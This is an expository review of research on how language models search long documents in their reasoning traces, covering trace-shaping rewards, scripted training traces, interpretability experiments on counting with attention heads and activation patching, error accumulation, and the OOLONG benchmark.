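Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) had made such a count five months earlier in *QwenLong-L1*. They began with distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1's traces. They fine-tuned these on 5,305 further examples from R1, then applied reinforcement learning with texts of up to 20,000 tokens, and later up to 60,000. They rewarded an answer if it matched the reference exactly or a small judge model rated it equivalent.

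At intervals during training, DeepSeek-V3 counted four behaviours in the models' traces:

- *Grounding* is recalling relevant information from the document.
- *Subgoal setting* is dividing the question into smaller ones.
- *Backtracking* is noticing an error and changing the approach.
- *Verification* is checking an answer.

These four behaviors correspond roughly to the pattern in LoongRL, with subgoal setting as the plan, grounding as retrieval, and the other two as the recheck. Grounding was the most frequent. All four became more common during reinforcement learning, while the models' scores rose. The models already showed all four at the start, so training here strengthened habits they had probably picked up from R1.

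Fine-tuning also made the behaviours much more common, but Wan and colleagues found that performance didn't improve proportionally. In their main results, fine-tuning raised the 14B model's average from 64.2 to 65.0, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.3. Fine-tuning helped the 32B model more, raising its average from 65.6 to 68.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 70.7. Wan and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model the surface of the reasoning more than the skill.

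The labels contribute to the problem. One example given for grounding is "Let me look through the provided text to find...", which announces a search. Counting such sentences measures how often the model writes that it is searching, but doesn't measure how well it searches.

In one of their cases, a question asks for the total cost of a company's notes, combining the offering cost with the first year's interest. The figures are in three neighbouring paragraphs among about 400. The notes raised $300 million at 8% interest, with a discount of $7.5 million and expenses of $0.9 million, so the answer is 24 + 7.5 + 0.9 = $32.4 million. A sentence about when interest payments begin misled the original 14B model. The fine-tuned model kept rechecking its work and analysing unrelated documents until it reached the 10,000-token limit without an answer. The model trained with reinforcement learning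 also followed irrelevant details at first, but it then rechecked its work, discarded those details and got the answer right.

### Rewards for the trace itself

Some researchers also reward what the model writes before the answer, which shows more directly how a reward can shape a trace. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) were concerned that models copy long stretches of the document into their reasoning. They measured copying as the share of short token sequences in the trace that also occur in the document. On arithmetic problems buried in 8,000 tokens of text, the share of three-token sequences that were copied ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 44% for Qwen3.5-9B, with five other models in between. Copying increased in all seven models as the text got longer, reaching 71% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and 30% for Claude at 64,000 tokens. Claude's figures may be low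 partly because Anthropic returns summaries of the reasoning for its newer models.

Traces that copied heavily from the document were more likely to end in wrong answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 55–64% when less than 40% of the ten-token sequences in the trace came from the document. As copying rose above that level, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the traces nearly tripled in length. Correct traces also copied more from the relevant passages and less from the rest. Quotation made DeepSeek-R1's snooze-button trace easy to check, but these results suggest it is a good sign only when it is selective.

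Fang and colleagues then built this finding into the reward:

R = R_acc + 0.1 × overlap with the evidence − 0.3 × overlap with everything else

R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained the same models with the full reward, with R_acc alone, and with R_acc plus the evidence term. This is how Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did on RULER tasks of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Reward | Score | Average length of trace |
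| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer only | 93.1 | 2,808 tokens |
| Plus overlap with the evidence | 90.7 | 5,727 tokens |
| Plus penalty for other copying | 96.2 | 2,066 tokens |

Rewarding overlap with the evidence doubled the length of the traces and made the answers worse, though a reader might take the longer traces for more thorough searches. Adding the penalty shortened the traces and improved the answers, but the penalty isn't enough by itself. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, a reward with the penalty but no evidence term averaged 72.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 78.5 for rewarding only the answer and 81.3 for the full formula.

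*LongTraceRL* (2026) also rewards intermediate reasoning, using a checklist of the people, places and other entities involved. This raised Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks by 5.7 points, 2.5 more than the best competing method. But such rewards make traces less useful as independent evidence of what a model needed to answer, because a model rewarded for mentioning the right passage mentions it partly for that reason.

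### Page-by-page traces that ran past the last page

In *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, Veselka (2026) used a program to assemble reasoning traces and then fine-tuned models to reproduce them, rather than leaving the search procedure to reinforcement learning. The models receive documents as up to 336 page images at a time and answer questions about their text, tables and charts.

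To build a trace, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) looked at each page separately, along with the question. It wrote down any relevant evidence and scored the page's relevance from 0 to 10. In the first version, the program then listed every page in document order, giving the evidence for pages that scored above a threshold and marking the rest "irrelevant". One published trace, for a question about deaths on subway systems, dismisses page 1, gives some related figures from page 2 and the required average from page 3, adds yearly figures from page 4, and dismisses page 5.

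This kind of search looks very methodical, and it is easy to audit because it accounts for every page. But models trained on such traces often kept listing pages well beyond the end of the document, sometimes endlessly. Veselka's explanation is that the examples taught them to continue. In a trace for a 100-page document, 99 page entries are followed by another page entry, and only one is followed by the end of the list. Most entries are also the same word, "irrelevant", so little in the text marks where the list should stop.

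The looping also shows that a page number in a trace doesn't always come from a page in the document. An entry for page 140 of a 120-page document can't be based on anything the model saw, and the entries before it may come as much from a habit of counting upwards as from the pages themselves. The problem may be the long runs of identical entries more than the listing itself, and researchers have also trained small transformers on traces that count items by listing them.

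The second version of the traces included only relevant pages, 24 at most, with the most relevant first. A trace about state-owned enterprises in trade agreements, for example, begins with page 4 and then goes to page 1. The looping disappeared. Veselka tested the results on a benchmark of questions about long documents, a corrected version of MMLongBench-Doc:

| Training data for Mistral Small 3.1 | Score |
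| --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model's | 41.4 |
| Answers without traces | 44.8 |
| Page-by-page traces | 45.1 |
| Traces by a larger reasoning model | 45.5 |
| Traces ordered by relevance | 49.3 |

Training on the page-by-page traces worked no better than training on answers alone, within the variation between runs. Traces written by a reasoning model, Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking, were no better than answers alone either. The traces ordered by relevance did clearly better than all of these. They scored 87.8, compared with 83.5 for the page-by-page traces, averaged over several visual-document benchmarks and adjusted for their different scales.

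The improvement can't all be attributed to the order of the pages, because Veselka also changed other things, such as how the answers were generated and how the pages were numbered, and didn't test the changes separately. In the second version, the model that scored the pages was told which ones the question came from and instructed to score them highly. The ranking in the training traces therefore comes partly from information that no model would have when answering a new question.

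A trace ordered by relevance is also closer to a list of results than to a record of a search. To put page 4 first, a model must have some idea that page 4 matters most before it writes the first line. Any search took place before the trace or in the computation behind its first tokens.

The top-scoring model answered directly, without writing out a trace, and averaged 132 tokens. Veselka made it by moving the original model's weights a quarter of the way toward the fine-tuned model's. A model moved halfway wrote visible reasoning for 77% of the questions and averaged 1,637 tokens, but scored about the same, at 48.2. Training on search traces evidently helped even when the model didn't write one.

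Veselka believes that the mixed models carry out a compressed form of the procedure internally. The evidence comes from removing a prompt marker that accompanied the traces during training. Without the marker, Qwen3 VL 32B's score on the same benchmark fell from 58.2 to 54.9. Mistral's score barely changed there (49.3 to 49.2), but it fell on some other benchmarks. The marker therefore triggers something useful in at least some cases, but these results don't show that the models are ranking pages internally.

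### A scripted search for a pink sign

Fu, You and colleagues (2026) went further in *LogT* by scripting how a model makes a discovery. Their models answer questions about small details in large photographs and can call a tool that zooms in on part of the image, so a trace alternates between text and enlarged crops.

Fu and colleagues based the training traces on three strategies that they attribute to people. An easy question gets a direct answer. If the question mentions a landmark, the search starts there, for instance at a person before moving to the person's backpack. Without such a clue, the search covers the image region by region. One model writes an outline of the steps using only the question and a description of the photograph. A second model then turns the outline into a full trace with calls to the zoom tool.

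In the published example of a region-by-region search, the target is a pink sign held by someone in a crowd. The outline divides the crowd into four regions, from left to right. The search zooms in on the crowd and then on its left part, finds nothing there, and moves to the centre-left. After finding the sign there and zooming in on it, the search ends with an answer to the question, leaving the other two regions unexamined.

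The model that wrote this trace was given the sign's location from the start. Its input included the photograph with the target marked by a red box, an enlarged crop of the target, and the outline. It was instructed to mention none of this and to "simulate a realistic, step-by-step visual discovery process". For region-by-region searches, it was also told to use at most four large regions, follow a fixed order, and stop once the target was in view. The look at the left side of the crowd was therefore simulated, and the trace is by design an unfaithful report of how the model found the sign.

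The trained model's searches are still real. When it answers a new question, it has no red box, and each zoom returns a crop that can affect what it does next. Fu and colleagues checked the zooms on a benchmark that marks the correct regions, counting a response as accurate if at least one zoom covered 80% or more of the target. After fine-tuning on 7,100 examples, 72% of the responses that needed the tool met this standard. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 94%, although it rewarded only correct answers and the required format. The average score across seven test sets rose from 50.2 for the original model to 59.6 after fine-tuning and 67.3 after reinforcement learning.

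The final model's orderly searches follow a template from fine-tuning, which set the regions, their order and the rule for stopping. Reinforcement learning then rewarded whatever led to correct answers, and may have kept the procedure because it worked or because nothing penalised it. The outlines do seem to have helped, since replacing them with a few fixed examples of the strategies lowered the score after reinforcement learning by 2.9 points. But a reader can't tell from the text of a left-to-right search which steps the model needs and which it has only copied.

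Three annotators compared 100 of the model's responses with those of an earlier model, Mini-o3, on correctness, coherence and efficient use of the tool. They preferred the new model's responses in 59% of cases and judged 14% to be ties. Because the scripts had supplied the coherence, this preference is weak evidence of whether the traces describe how the model reached its answers.

Fu and colleagues point out that the training traces for another system, Pixel Reasoner, also include scripted mistakes, in which the model zooms in on a region that is wrong or too broad. A model trained on such traces may look in the wrong place, notice and correct itself because it is imitating its training examples.

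## Counting records scattered through a text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, compared the search shown in a trace with the model's internal activity. They had open-weight models count records in long passages and recorded where the models attended as they wrote each line. They then altered the models' internal states to see the effect on the rest of the trace and the answer.

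### Twelve comparisons with and without a trace

The passages come from Paul Graham's essays, as did Kamradt's original haystack. Shan and colleagues inserted between 1 and 20 records at random sentence boundaries, all in the same form: "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." No city or score occurs twice in a passage. The model has to report how many records there are. Any one record is easy to find because they all share the same wording, but it is hard to find every one without counting any twice.

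The distinct city names matter because a model can carry a running value through its trace only if it can name that value and find it again in the text. Dai and Fan (2026) argue this in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, based on tests with identical items.

The passages were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long, with 30 passages for each combination of length and count. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the same model ran in both thinking and non-thinking mode. The other two compared a reasoning model with a separate non-reasoning version, so those pairs also differ in training. In non-thinking mode, the model had to reply with only the total.

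Thinking raised the average accuracy in every comparison, by 28 to 63 percentage points. These are six of the twelve:

| Model | Without a trace | With a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.5% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B (separate versions) | 50.1% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28.4% | 59.8% |

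Without a reasoning trace, models failed to count large numbers of records even in short passages. In passages of 1,000 tokens, or about two printed pages, median accuracy fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. With a trace, models could count many more records, but they were less accurate in long passages. Gemma-4-E4B with a trace counted five records correctly every time at 1,000 tokens but only 43% of the time at 20,000 tokens, compared with 33% without a trace at that longer length.

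Shan and colleagues also tested two larger models on passages of up to 100,000 tokens. Thinking still helped on average, raising Qwen3-32B's score from 29% to 73% and Gemma-4-31B's from 40% to 88%. But when a 100,000-token passage contained a single record, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 without a trace and 14 times out of 30 with a trace. In 12 of the 16 failures with a trace, the trace reached the 4,096-token limit. Nine of these traces repeated phrases, and the other three kept listing years, paragraph numbers or supposed records, much as Veselka's models kept listing pages after the document had ended. Qwen3-32B ran without its usual extension for long texts in this test, which may have contributed to the failures.

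Much of the gain seems to come from listing the records rather than from thinking mode itself. Shan and colleagues switched thinking off and told the model to list every record as a bullet point, in order and without numbers, before giving the total. On 300 passages of about 10,000 tokens, each containing 1 to 10 records, Qwen3-8B produced a perfect list and the right total for 297, and Gemma-4-E4B did so for 229.

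### Broad and targeted retrieval

Shan and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens to see what the list changes inside the model. Both models are small, and nobody has yet shown that larger ones work the same way.

In non-thinking mode, the model has to bring the count together at one point, the token just before the number. Some attention heads there spread their attention over many records at once, which Shan and colleagues call *broad retrieval*. They score each head by how much attention it gives the records and how many of them it covers:

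B = M × exp(H) / N

N is the number of records, and M is the share of the head's attention that falls on all of them together. H is the entropy of the way this attention divides among the records,

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_N ln p_N),

where p_j is the fraction of M that goes to record j. If one record gets everything, H is 0 and exp(H) is 1. If all N get the same, H is ln N and exp(H) is N. So exp(H) gives the effective number of records the head attends to.

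Suppose a passage has four records and a head puts 60% of its attention on them, so that M = 0.6. If it spreads that attention evenly over all four, exp(H) is 4 and B = 0.6 × 4/4 = 0.6. If it splits it evenly between two, exp(H) is 2 and B = 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.3. If it puts it all on one, exp(H) is 1 and B = 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15.

In the 32 highest-scoring of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, the effective number of records averaged 81% of the records in the passage. Most of Gemma-4-E4B's layers cover only nearby text, so Shan and colleagues considered only the 56 heads that cover the whole passage. In the top six of these, the average was 80%.

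When the model writes a trace, attention moves from record to record. Just before the model writes the next item in its list, some heads concentrate on the record that the item will name. This is *targeted retrieval*, and its score is simpler:

T = the share of the head's attention that falls on the next record

A head that puts 0.5 of its attention on the next record and 0.1 on the others has T = 0.5. In one example with ten records, when a Qwen head was about to supply the third, fourth and fifth items, 92%, 89% and 90% of the attention it gave to records went to the right one. In these traces, attention follows the order of the list.

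T resembles the measure in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), which also rates heads by the share of attention they give to the relevant facts rather than by literal copying.

Broad retrieval works less well for counting as the number of records grows, because a head's attention weights always add up to one and each further record adds less to the records' total share. Suppose each record gets a tenth of the weight of all the non-record text combined. Then n records together get n/(n + 10) of the attention. Going from one record to two raises their share from 9% to 17%, but going from nine to ten raises it only from 47% to 50%. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) derives this effect for models that count objects in pictures, where the internal states for neighbouring counts move closer together as the number of objects grows.

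Shan and colleagues measured something similar in text. They compared each model's average internal state just before it answered for neighbouring counts, such as eight and nine records. Near ten records, the gap between neighbouring counts was only 6% of the gap near one record in Qwen, and 11% in Gemma. The variation between passages with the same count changed much less. They suspect that noise also builds up as heads take in more records, but their measurements mainly show the gaps shrinking.

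Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found another problem with answering directly. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. They then estimated how strongly the letter at each position affected the answer. Every letter should count equally, but when the models answered without a trace, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and performance was close to guessing. The influence was nearly even when the models produced a trace.

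The models' attention at the final step looked much the same in both modes, with most of it on the first and last letters. The more even result must therefore have come from what happened earlier, as the model wrote. In the traces that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the model attended to the letters in order as it counted them, and at the final step it attended partly to the counts it had written down.

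The examples from Xue and colleagues also include a recheck. Shan and colleagues used only lines that a program could match to records in the passage, and excluded the parts of traces in which the model reflects on its own work, including rechecks. In one of Xue and colleagues' traces, Gemma-4-E2B counted the letters in a 20-letter series and then rechecked, and its attention moved through the letters a second time. They chose this trace as an illustration, though, and point out that attention weights alone don't show what influences the answer.

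### States that keep the place

A model that counts also needs to track its progress internally. Shan and colleagues call the internal states that do this *counter states*. Models can form them without writing anything. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes many attention heads in Claude Haiku jointly estimating the number of characters in a line. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hasani, Izadi and colleagues found that single items in a list carry a count that researchers can extract and transfer elsewhere.

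To test how distinct these states are, Shan and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict each item's place in the order from the model's state at the end of that item. The classifier picks the place whose average state is closest. For Qwen, it was right 98% of the time for items in a trace and 46% of the time for the original records in non-thinking mode.

The 98% accuracy comes from a favorable set of traces that were complete and correct and numbered their items, so the classifier could have been picking up the printed number. Over the wider set of traces, including incorrect ones, accuracy was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma. Without a trace it was 46% and 40%, so the classifier could still tell the states apart more accurately when there was a trace.

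Even a classifier that read the count perfectly from the model's internal states wouldn't show that the model uses the count to answer. In non-thinking mode, Shan and colleagues found a direction in the internal states that tracked the count, but pushing the states along it didn't reliably raise or lower the model's answers.

### Interfering with the search

To get stronger evidence, Shan and colleagues switched off the heads with the highest scores. In non-thinking mode, switching off the broad heads changed the reported count by an average of 54.5% of the true count for Qwen and 24.7% for Gemma. Switching off equal numbers of random heads in the same layers changed it by 4% for Qwen and 6% for Gemma.

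In thinking mode, they let the model write its list up to the last item and then switched off the targeted heads from there on. The table gives the increase in failures, in percentage points:

| Heads switched off | Qwen, next item | Qwen, total | Gemma, next item | Gemma, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted | 60 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Random, same layers | 10 | 37 | 7 | 57 |

The result for the next item is easier to interpret than the result for the totals. The heads stayed off while the model finished its trace and answered, so some of the wrong totals reflect general damage to the model, which would also explain why turning off random heads did so much harm. The test used only ten traces per model.

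Finding the next item also depended on far fewer heads in Gemma than in Qwen. In Gemma, switching off a single head reduced the number of correct next items from eight out of ten to one. Qwen still found the next item at least nine times out of ten with 64 heads switched off, though all ten of its totals were wrong. With 64 random heads off, 87% of the totals were right. Switching off 128 heads, a ninth of all the heads in Qwen, reduced correct next items to four out of ten. When the team switched off smaller sets, other heads in later layers sometimes paid more attention to the next record, which suggests that Qwen has backup heads.

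The targeted heads also matter in related searches. In one task, Shan and colleagues asked the models for the record at a given position, such as the seventh of ten. In another, they asked for the number of records of one kind, such as cities, in a passage that also had another kind, such as flowers. With a trace, Qwen was right 98% of the time on the first task and 96% on the second, compared with 13% and 32% without one. They then selected heads for each task and switched off 128 of them in the middle of a trace. Qwen wrote the correct next item in 11% of the first task's traces and 16.5% of the second's. With random heads switched off instead, it did so in 98% and 91%. The gap was smaller in Gemma but in the same direction.

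#### Moving the model's place in the list

Activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another, gives a more specific test. Suppose the records in a passage are Lima, Oslo, Cairo, Quito, Perth and Hanoi, in that order, and the model has listed the first three. The researchers copy the internal states from a later point, where the model has just written the Quito item, over the states at the Cairo item. The text still ends with Cairo. If the model relies on the text alone, it should write Quito next, but if it relies on the copied states, it should skip Quito and write Perth.

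Shan and colleagues did this at three places in each of ten lists per model, changing one layer only. Qwen continued from the later record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. As a control, they copied each item's own states back into place, and Qwen skipped ahead in none of the trials and Gemma in 2. After a successful skip, Qwen also gave the correct next item from the new place in all 24 cases and Gemma in 20 of 21, without further intervention.

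The researchers used traces without numbers, because the model could have told from numbers where it was. Qwen wrote its traces that way unprompted, while Gemma followed an instruction to put each record on a line beginning "FOUND:".

Copying earlier states into a later item had the opposite effect. Qwen repeated the last record it had listed in 29 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 22 of 30. Gemma then usually continued in order, but Qwen did in only 5 of its 29 cases. Shan and colleagues suggest that writing a record twice may prompt Qwen to recheck or start again, but they didn't test this.

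The copied states at the Quito item presumably represent Quito as well as any count, so the model could be looking for the record after Quito without keeping count. Copying the states of the whole item worked better than copying only its last token or last four tokens, which fits either explanation. The experiment shows that the states at a trace item determine where the search goes next, but it doesn't isolate a number that goes up by one with each item.

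In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B lists divided into parts and had it write a count for each part before the total. In their example, one list has parts of 7, 4 and 8 items, which makes 19, and another has parts of 5, 6 and 3, which makes 14. They swapped the model's internal states at the second count between the two runs and left the written text unchanged. The first total became 7 + 6 + 8 = 21, and the second became 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. The model added the number in its internal state at the written count, even when the visible digit was different.

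#### Erasing the records or the trace

Shan and colleagues also tested where the answer comes from once the list is complete. They kept the finished trace and set the model's internal states to zero, either for the records in the passage or for the entire trace, before it gave the total. The essays around the records stayed as they were. With 100 passages per model, the share of correct answers was:

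| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing erased | 97% | 70% |
| Records in the passage erased | 97% | 70% |
| Trace erased | 1% | 15% |

By this point, the models evidently no longer needed the records. The low scores without the trace are harder to interpret. Qwen counted correctly 87% of the time without any trace in a separate set of passages with one to five records, so it should have scored well above 1% here by falling back on broad retrieval. A long run of zeros is unlike anything in the model's training and may have disrupted its processing. Or a model may not go back to the passage for its answer once it has written a trace. Because the researchers erased the whole trace at once, the test can't show whether the model counts the listed items at the end or copies a total it has already written.

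The models depended less completely on their lists when they wrote them as bullets with thinking switched off. Erasing the records lowered Qwen's accuracy from 100% to 91% and Gemma's from 79% to 62%, while erasing the list lowered Qwen's to 12% and Gemma's to 30%. In this setting, the models seem to use the passage as well as the list to answer.

The interventions show that these two models use the list to reach the total. Attention patterns alone could not establish this, because the heads might follow the records while the total came from somewhere else. When the targeted heads are turned off, the list breaks down. When one item is given the wrong states, the list continues from the wrong place. When the trace is removed, the total is wrong even though the passage is intact, which should not happen if the model found the total some other way. However, Shan and colleagues ran these tests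 on different sets of traces and didn't follow a single trace through every stage.

The results also suggest that individual lines are faithful. When the model writes an item that names Quito, the heads it needs for that item are attending to the Quito record, so the line describes a lookup that happens as the model writes it. Nobody could have confirmed the same for DeepSeek-R1's snooze-button quotation. This evidence covers only lines that list a record, and a sentence such as "let me recheck" would need its own test.

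### How errors add up

Targeted retrieval replaces one hard step with many easy ones, each of which can go wrong. If the model fails at each record with probability g, and the failures are independent, it gets all N records right with probability

(1 − g)^N.

This is the calculation that applied to CHASE-QA's multi-part answers, but counting tasks can have many more parts. Doubling g shows how sensitive the total is:

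| Records | Correct totals if g = 0.02 | Correct totals if g = 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 82% | 66% |
| 20 | 67% | 44% |

When N × g is small, the chance of a wrong total is roughly N × g, so doubling the number of records roughly doubles that chance.

Shan and colleagues fitted this formula to the median accuracy of the twelve comparisons, with a separate g for each passage length and a small chance of failure unrelated to the count. When they left out one count at a time and predicted its accuracy from the others, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points. They estimated g from the final answers, and nobody observed the models missing one record in fifty.

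The formula also assumes that errors don't cancel out. If a model skips Lima and lists Oslo twice, the total is still right even though the list is wrong.

For long passages, g has to be larger. Gemma-4-E4B's 43% for five records at 20,000 tokens corresponds to a failure rate of about 15% per record, compared with practically zero at 1,000 tokens. *DySCO* suggests a reason. In its tests, certain retrieval heads kept ranking the right passage highly as the text got longer, but the amount of attention on that passage shrank in all heads.

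It is unclear how fast g grows. Within 20,000 tokens, a straight line fit the growth better than a logarithmic curve in eleven of the twelve comparisons. But when Shan and colleagues used that line to predict accuracy at 25,000 to 100,000 tokens, the predictions were typically off by 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B. Results on short documents are a poor guide to long ones, even for the same model and task.

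Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to show how much a small improvement in accuracy matters. A model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing about 69. To test whether the error rate stays constant, the researchers gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum as new words came in. Errors became more frequent as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong sums into the conversation history, non-thinking models made more errors afterwards, but thinking models did not.

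Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption of constant, independent errors on tasks that repeat one operation many times, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. They rejected it for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for short strings, then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps. The formula may therefore work well for up to 20 records, as it did for Shan and colleagues, and still greatly overestimate accuracy for a document with several hundred.

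Most errors seem to arise in the lookups rather than the final sum. In experiments by Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, five models had to write a count for each part of a list and then add up the counts. The models got the counts right only 48–94% of the time, but they correctly added whatever counts they had written 86–100% of the time.

### Two small transformers trained from scratch

Qwen and Gemma have had so much training that it is hard to tell where their way of counting comes from, so Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers. Each had four layers with eight heads and about 12.7 million parameters, less than a six-hundredth of Qwen3-8B's. Each was given 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare and had to count how often any of three given characters occurred. One learned from examples that went straight to the answer, and the other from examples that first listed the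 matching characters in order, without numbering them. Their training was otherwise the same.

After 10,000 training steps, the transformer that wrote lists was right 95% of the time and the one that didn't was right 21% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The transformer without lists had developed broad retrieval heads in its first layer, while the one with lists had developed targeted retrieval heads in its last layer. Neither was trained with reinforcement learning. Learning to predict the next token of example lists was enough to produce an item-by-item search, which fits the finding that fine-tuning on scripted traces gives models working search procedures.

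The transformer learned to use a list before it could write one. After 400 steps, when the researchers supplied a correct list, a classifier could read the right total from the transformer's internal state every time. When the transformer had to write the list itself, it gave the right total only 12% of the time.

The same interventions gave similar but weaker results here. Erasing the target characters from the input reduced the accuracy of the next list item from 96% to 21%, but did not affect the final answer once the list was complete. Erasing the list lowered the accuracy of the final answer from 95% to 59%. Accuracy may have stayed that high because each item adds exactly two tokens, which would let the transformer work out the count from the answer's position.

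Copying a list item's states to a neighbouring position made the transformer continue from the copied item 45% of the time, compared with 7% when its own states were put back. But random changes of the same size produced the same result 29% of the time, so disruption may account for much of the 45%. The researchers also trained each transformer only once. The experiment is good evidence that example lists can produce targeted retrieval, but much weaker evidence that a small transformer keeps its place through counter states, as Qwen and Gemma seem to do.

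## Labelling every line: plans that outrun the reasoning budget

The passages in Shan and colleagues' counting tests held at most 20 records, and listing 20 items in a trace takes only a few hundred tokens. Other questions depend on thousands of lines. To find out whether complaints about an app rose after March, a model has to judge every review. A trace that does this line by line can exhaust the reasoning budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may use for its trace and answer.

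*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds a test out of such questions. Its synthetic version, OOLONG-synth, uses ten collections of short texts that already had labels, such as phone messages marked as spam or not. It puts the texts into one long document, giving each a date and a user number but leaving out the labels. One collection consists of trivia questions labelled by the kind of answer they call for. "What is the highest waterfall in the United States?" belongs under locations, and a question about a perfect bowling score under numbers. The model has to work out the labels and then combine them, for example to name the most common label, decide which of two users asked more questions about places, or find the month in which one label first overtook another.

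Labelling a single line is meant to be easy, so Bertsch and colleagues removed every line that GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick both mislabelled. These lines made up at most 0.6% of any collection.

The other version, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and these counts are the answer key. Single events are harder to judge than in the synthetic version. In one scene, a player rolls, learns that a rule spoils the move, takes it back and rolls again, and the two rolls count as one. But far fewer lines matter, because most of the conversation is about something else.

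When the answer is a label, a date or a user, it is either right or wrong. When it is a number, the score is

0.75^|error|.

If the right number is 40 and the model answers 38, it gets 0.75² = 0.56. If it answers 30, it gets 0.06. The rule uses the absolute error, so the same relative error lowers the score more in a longer document. A count that is 5% too low scores 0.56 when the true number is 40 and 0.003 when it is 400. Part of the decline with length on these questions therefore comes from the scoring.

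These are some of the scores, by length of document in tokens:

| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
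| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Newer models probably do better, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), from October, still describes OOLONG-synth as a test that frontier models haven't saturated.

Wrong labels explain little of the decline. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each line, the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was no larger in long documents than in short ones. The models' main difficulty is finding the relevant lines and adding them up.

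### Where DeepSeek-R1's traces stop

DeepSeek-R1 did better than o4-mini on the transcripts but scored below random guessing on the synthetic documents. To find out why, Bertsch and colleagues read some of its traces, listed the problems they saw, and had GPT-5.6 Luna check 2,400 randomly chosen traces for each problem. According to these checks, 56.3% of the traces give no answer, 75.7% end mid-sentence, and 26.6% contain debate about whether the task is feasible for such a long input.

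The figures depend on the labelling model. In the first version of the study, GPT-5 nano did the labelling, and the shares were 60%, 64% and 17%. R1's scores are identical in both versions, so the traces probably came from the same runs, and with 2,400 traces, chance could move a share by only a point or two. The two models' disagreement about what counts as debating feasibility is understandable, but their 12-point disagreement about whether a text stops mid-sentence is more worrying, because that takes little judgement.

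By the newer figures, at least 19% of the traces contain an answer but end mid-sentence. Bertsch and colleagues describe such cases, in which the model proposes an answer, starts to double-check it, and reaches the output limit before finishing.

Running out of tokens can't fully explain R1's low score. About 44% of the traces give an answer, and R1 averaged 13.1 points over all attempts. If the sample is representative, the attempts with an answer averaged at most about 30 points, so most of those answers were wrong.

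One published trace shows the labelling plan in detail. The input is 21 pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and then say whether contradictions or entailments are more common. R1 first writes that it will classify the pairs, count the two labels and compare the counts. It then goes through the pairs by number, copying out both sentences, comparing them and giving a label. In pair 20, the first sentence praises the shopping in two parts of Los Angeles and the second mentions exclusive shoe stores. R1 leans towards "neutral", then begins to reconsider because shopping areas might include shoe stores, and the text breaks off.

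This plan is sensible, and R1 had almost completed it, with 19 of 21 labels assigned. Those labels may well have been enough to settle the question, but R1 kept no running count in the part of the trace that Bertsch and colleagues published, so that part contains no interim result.

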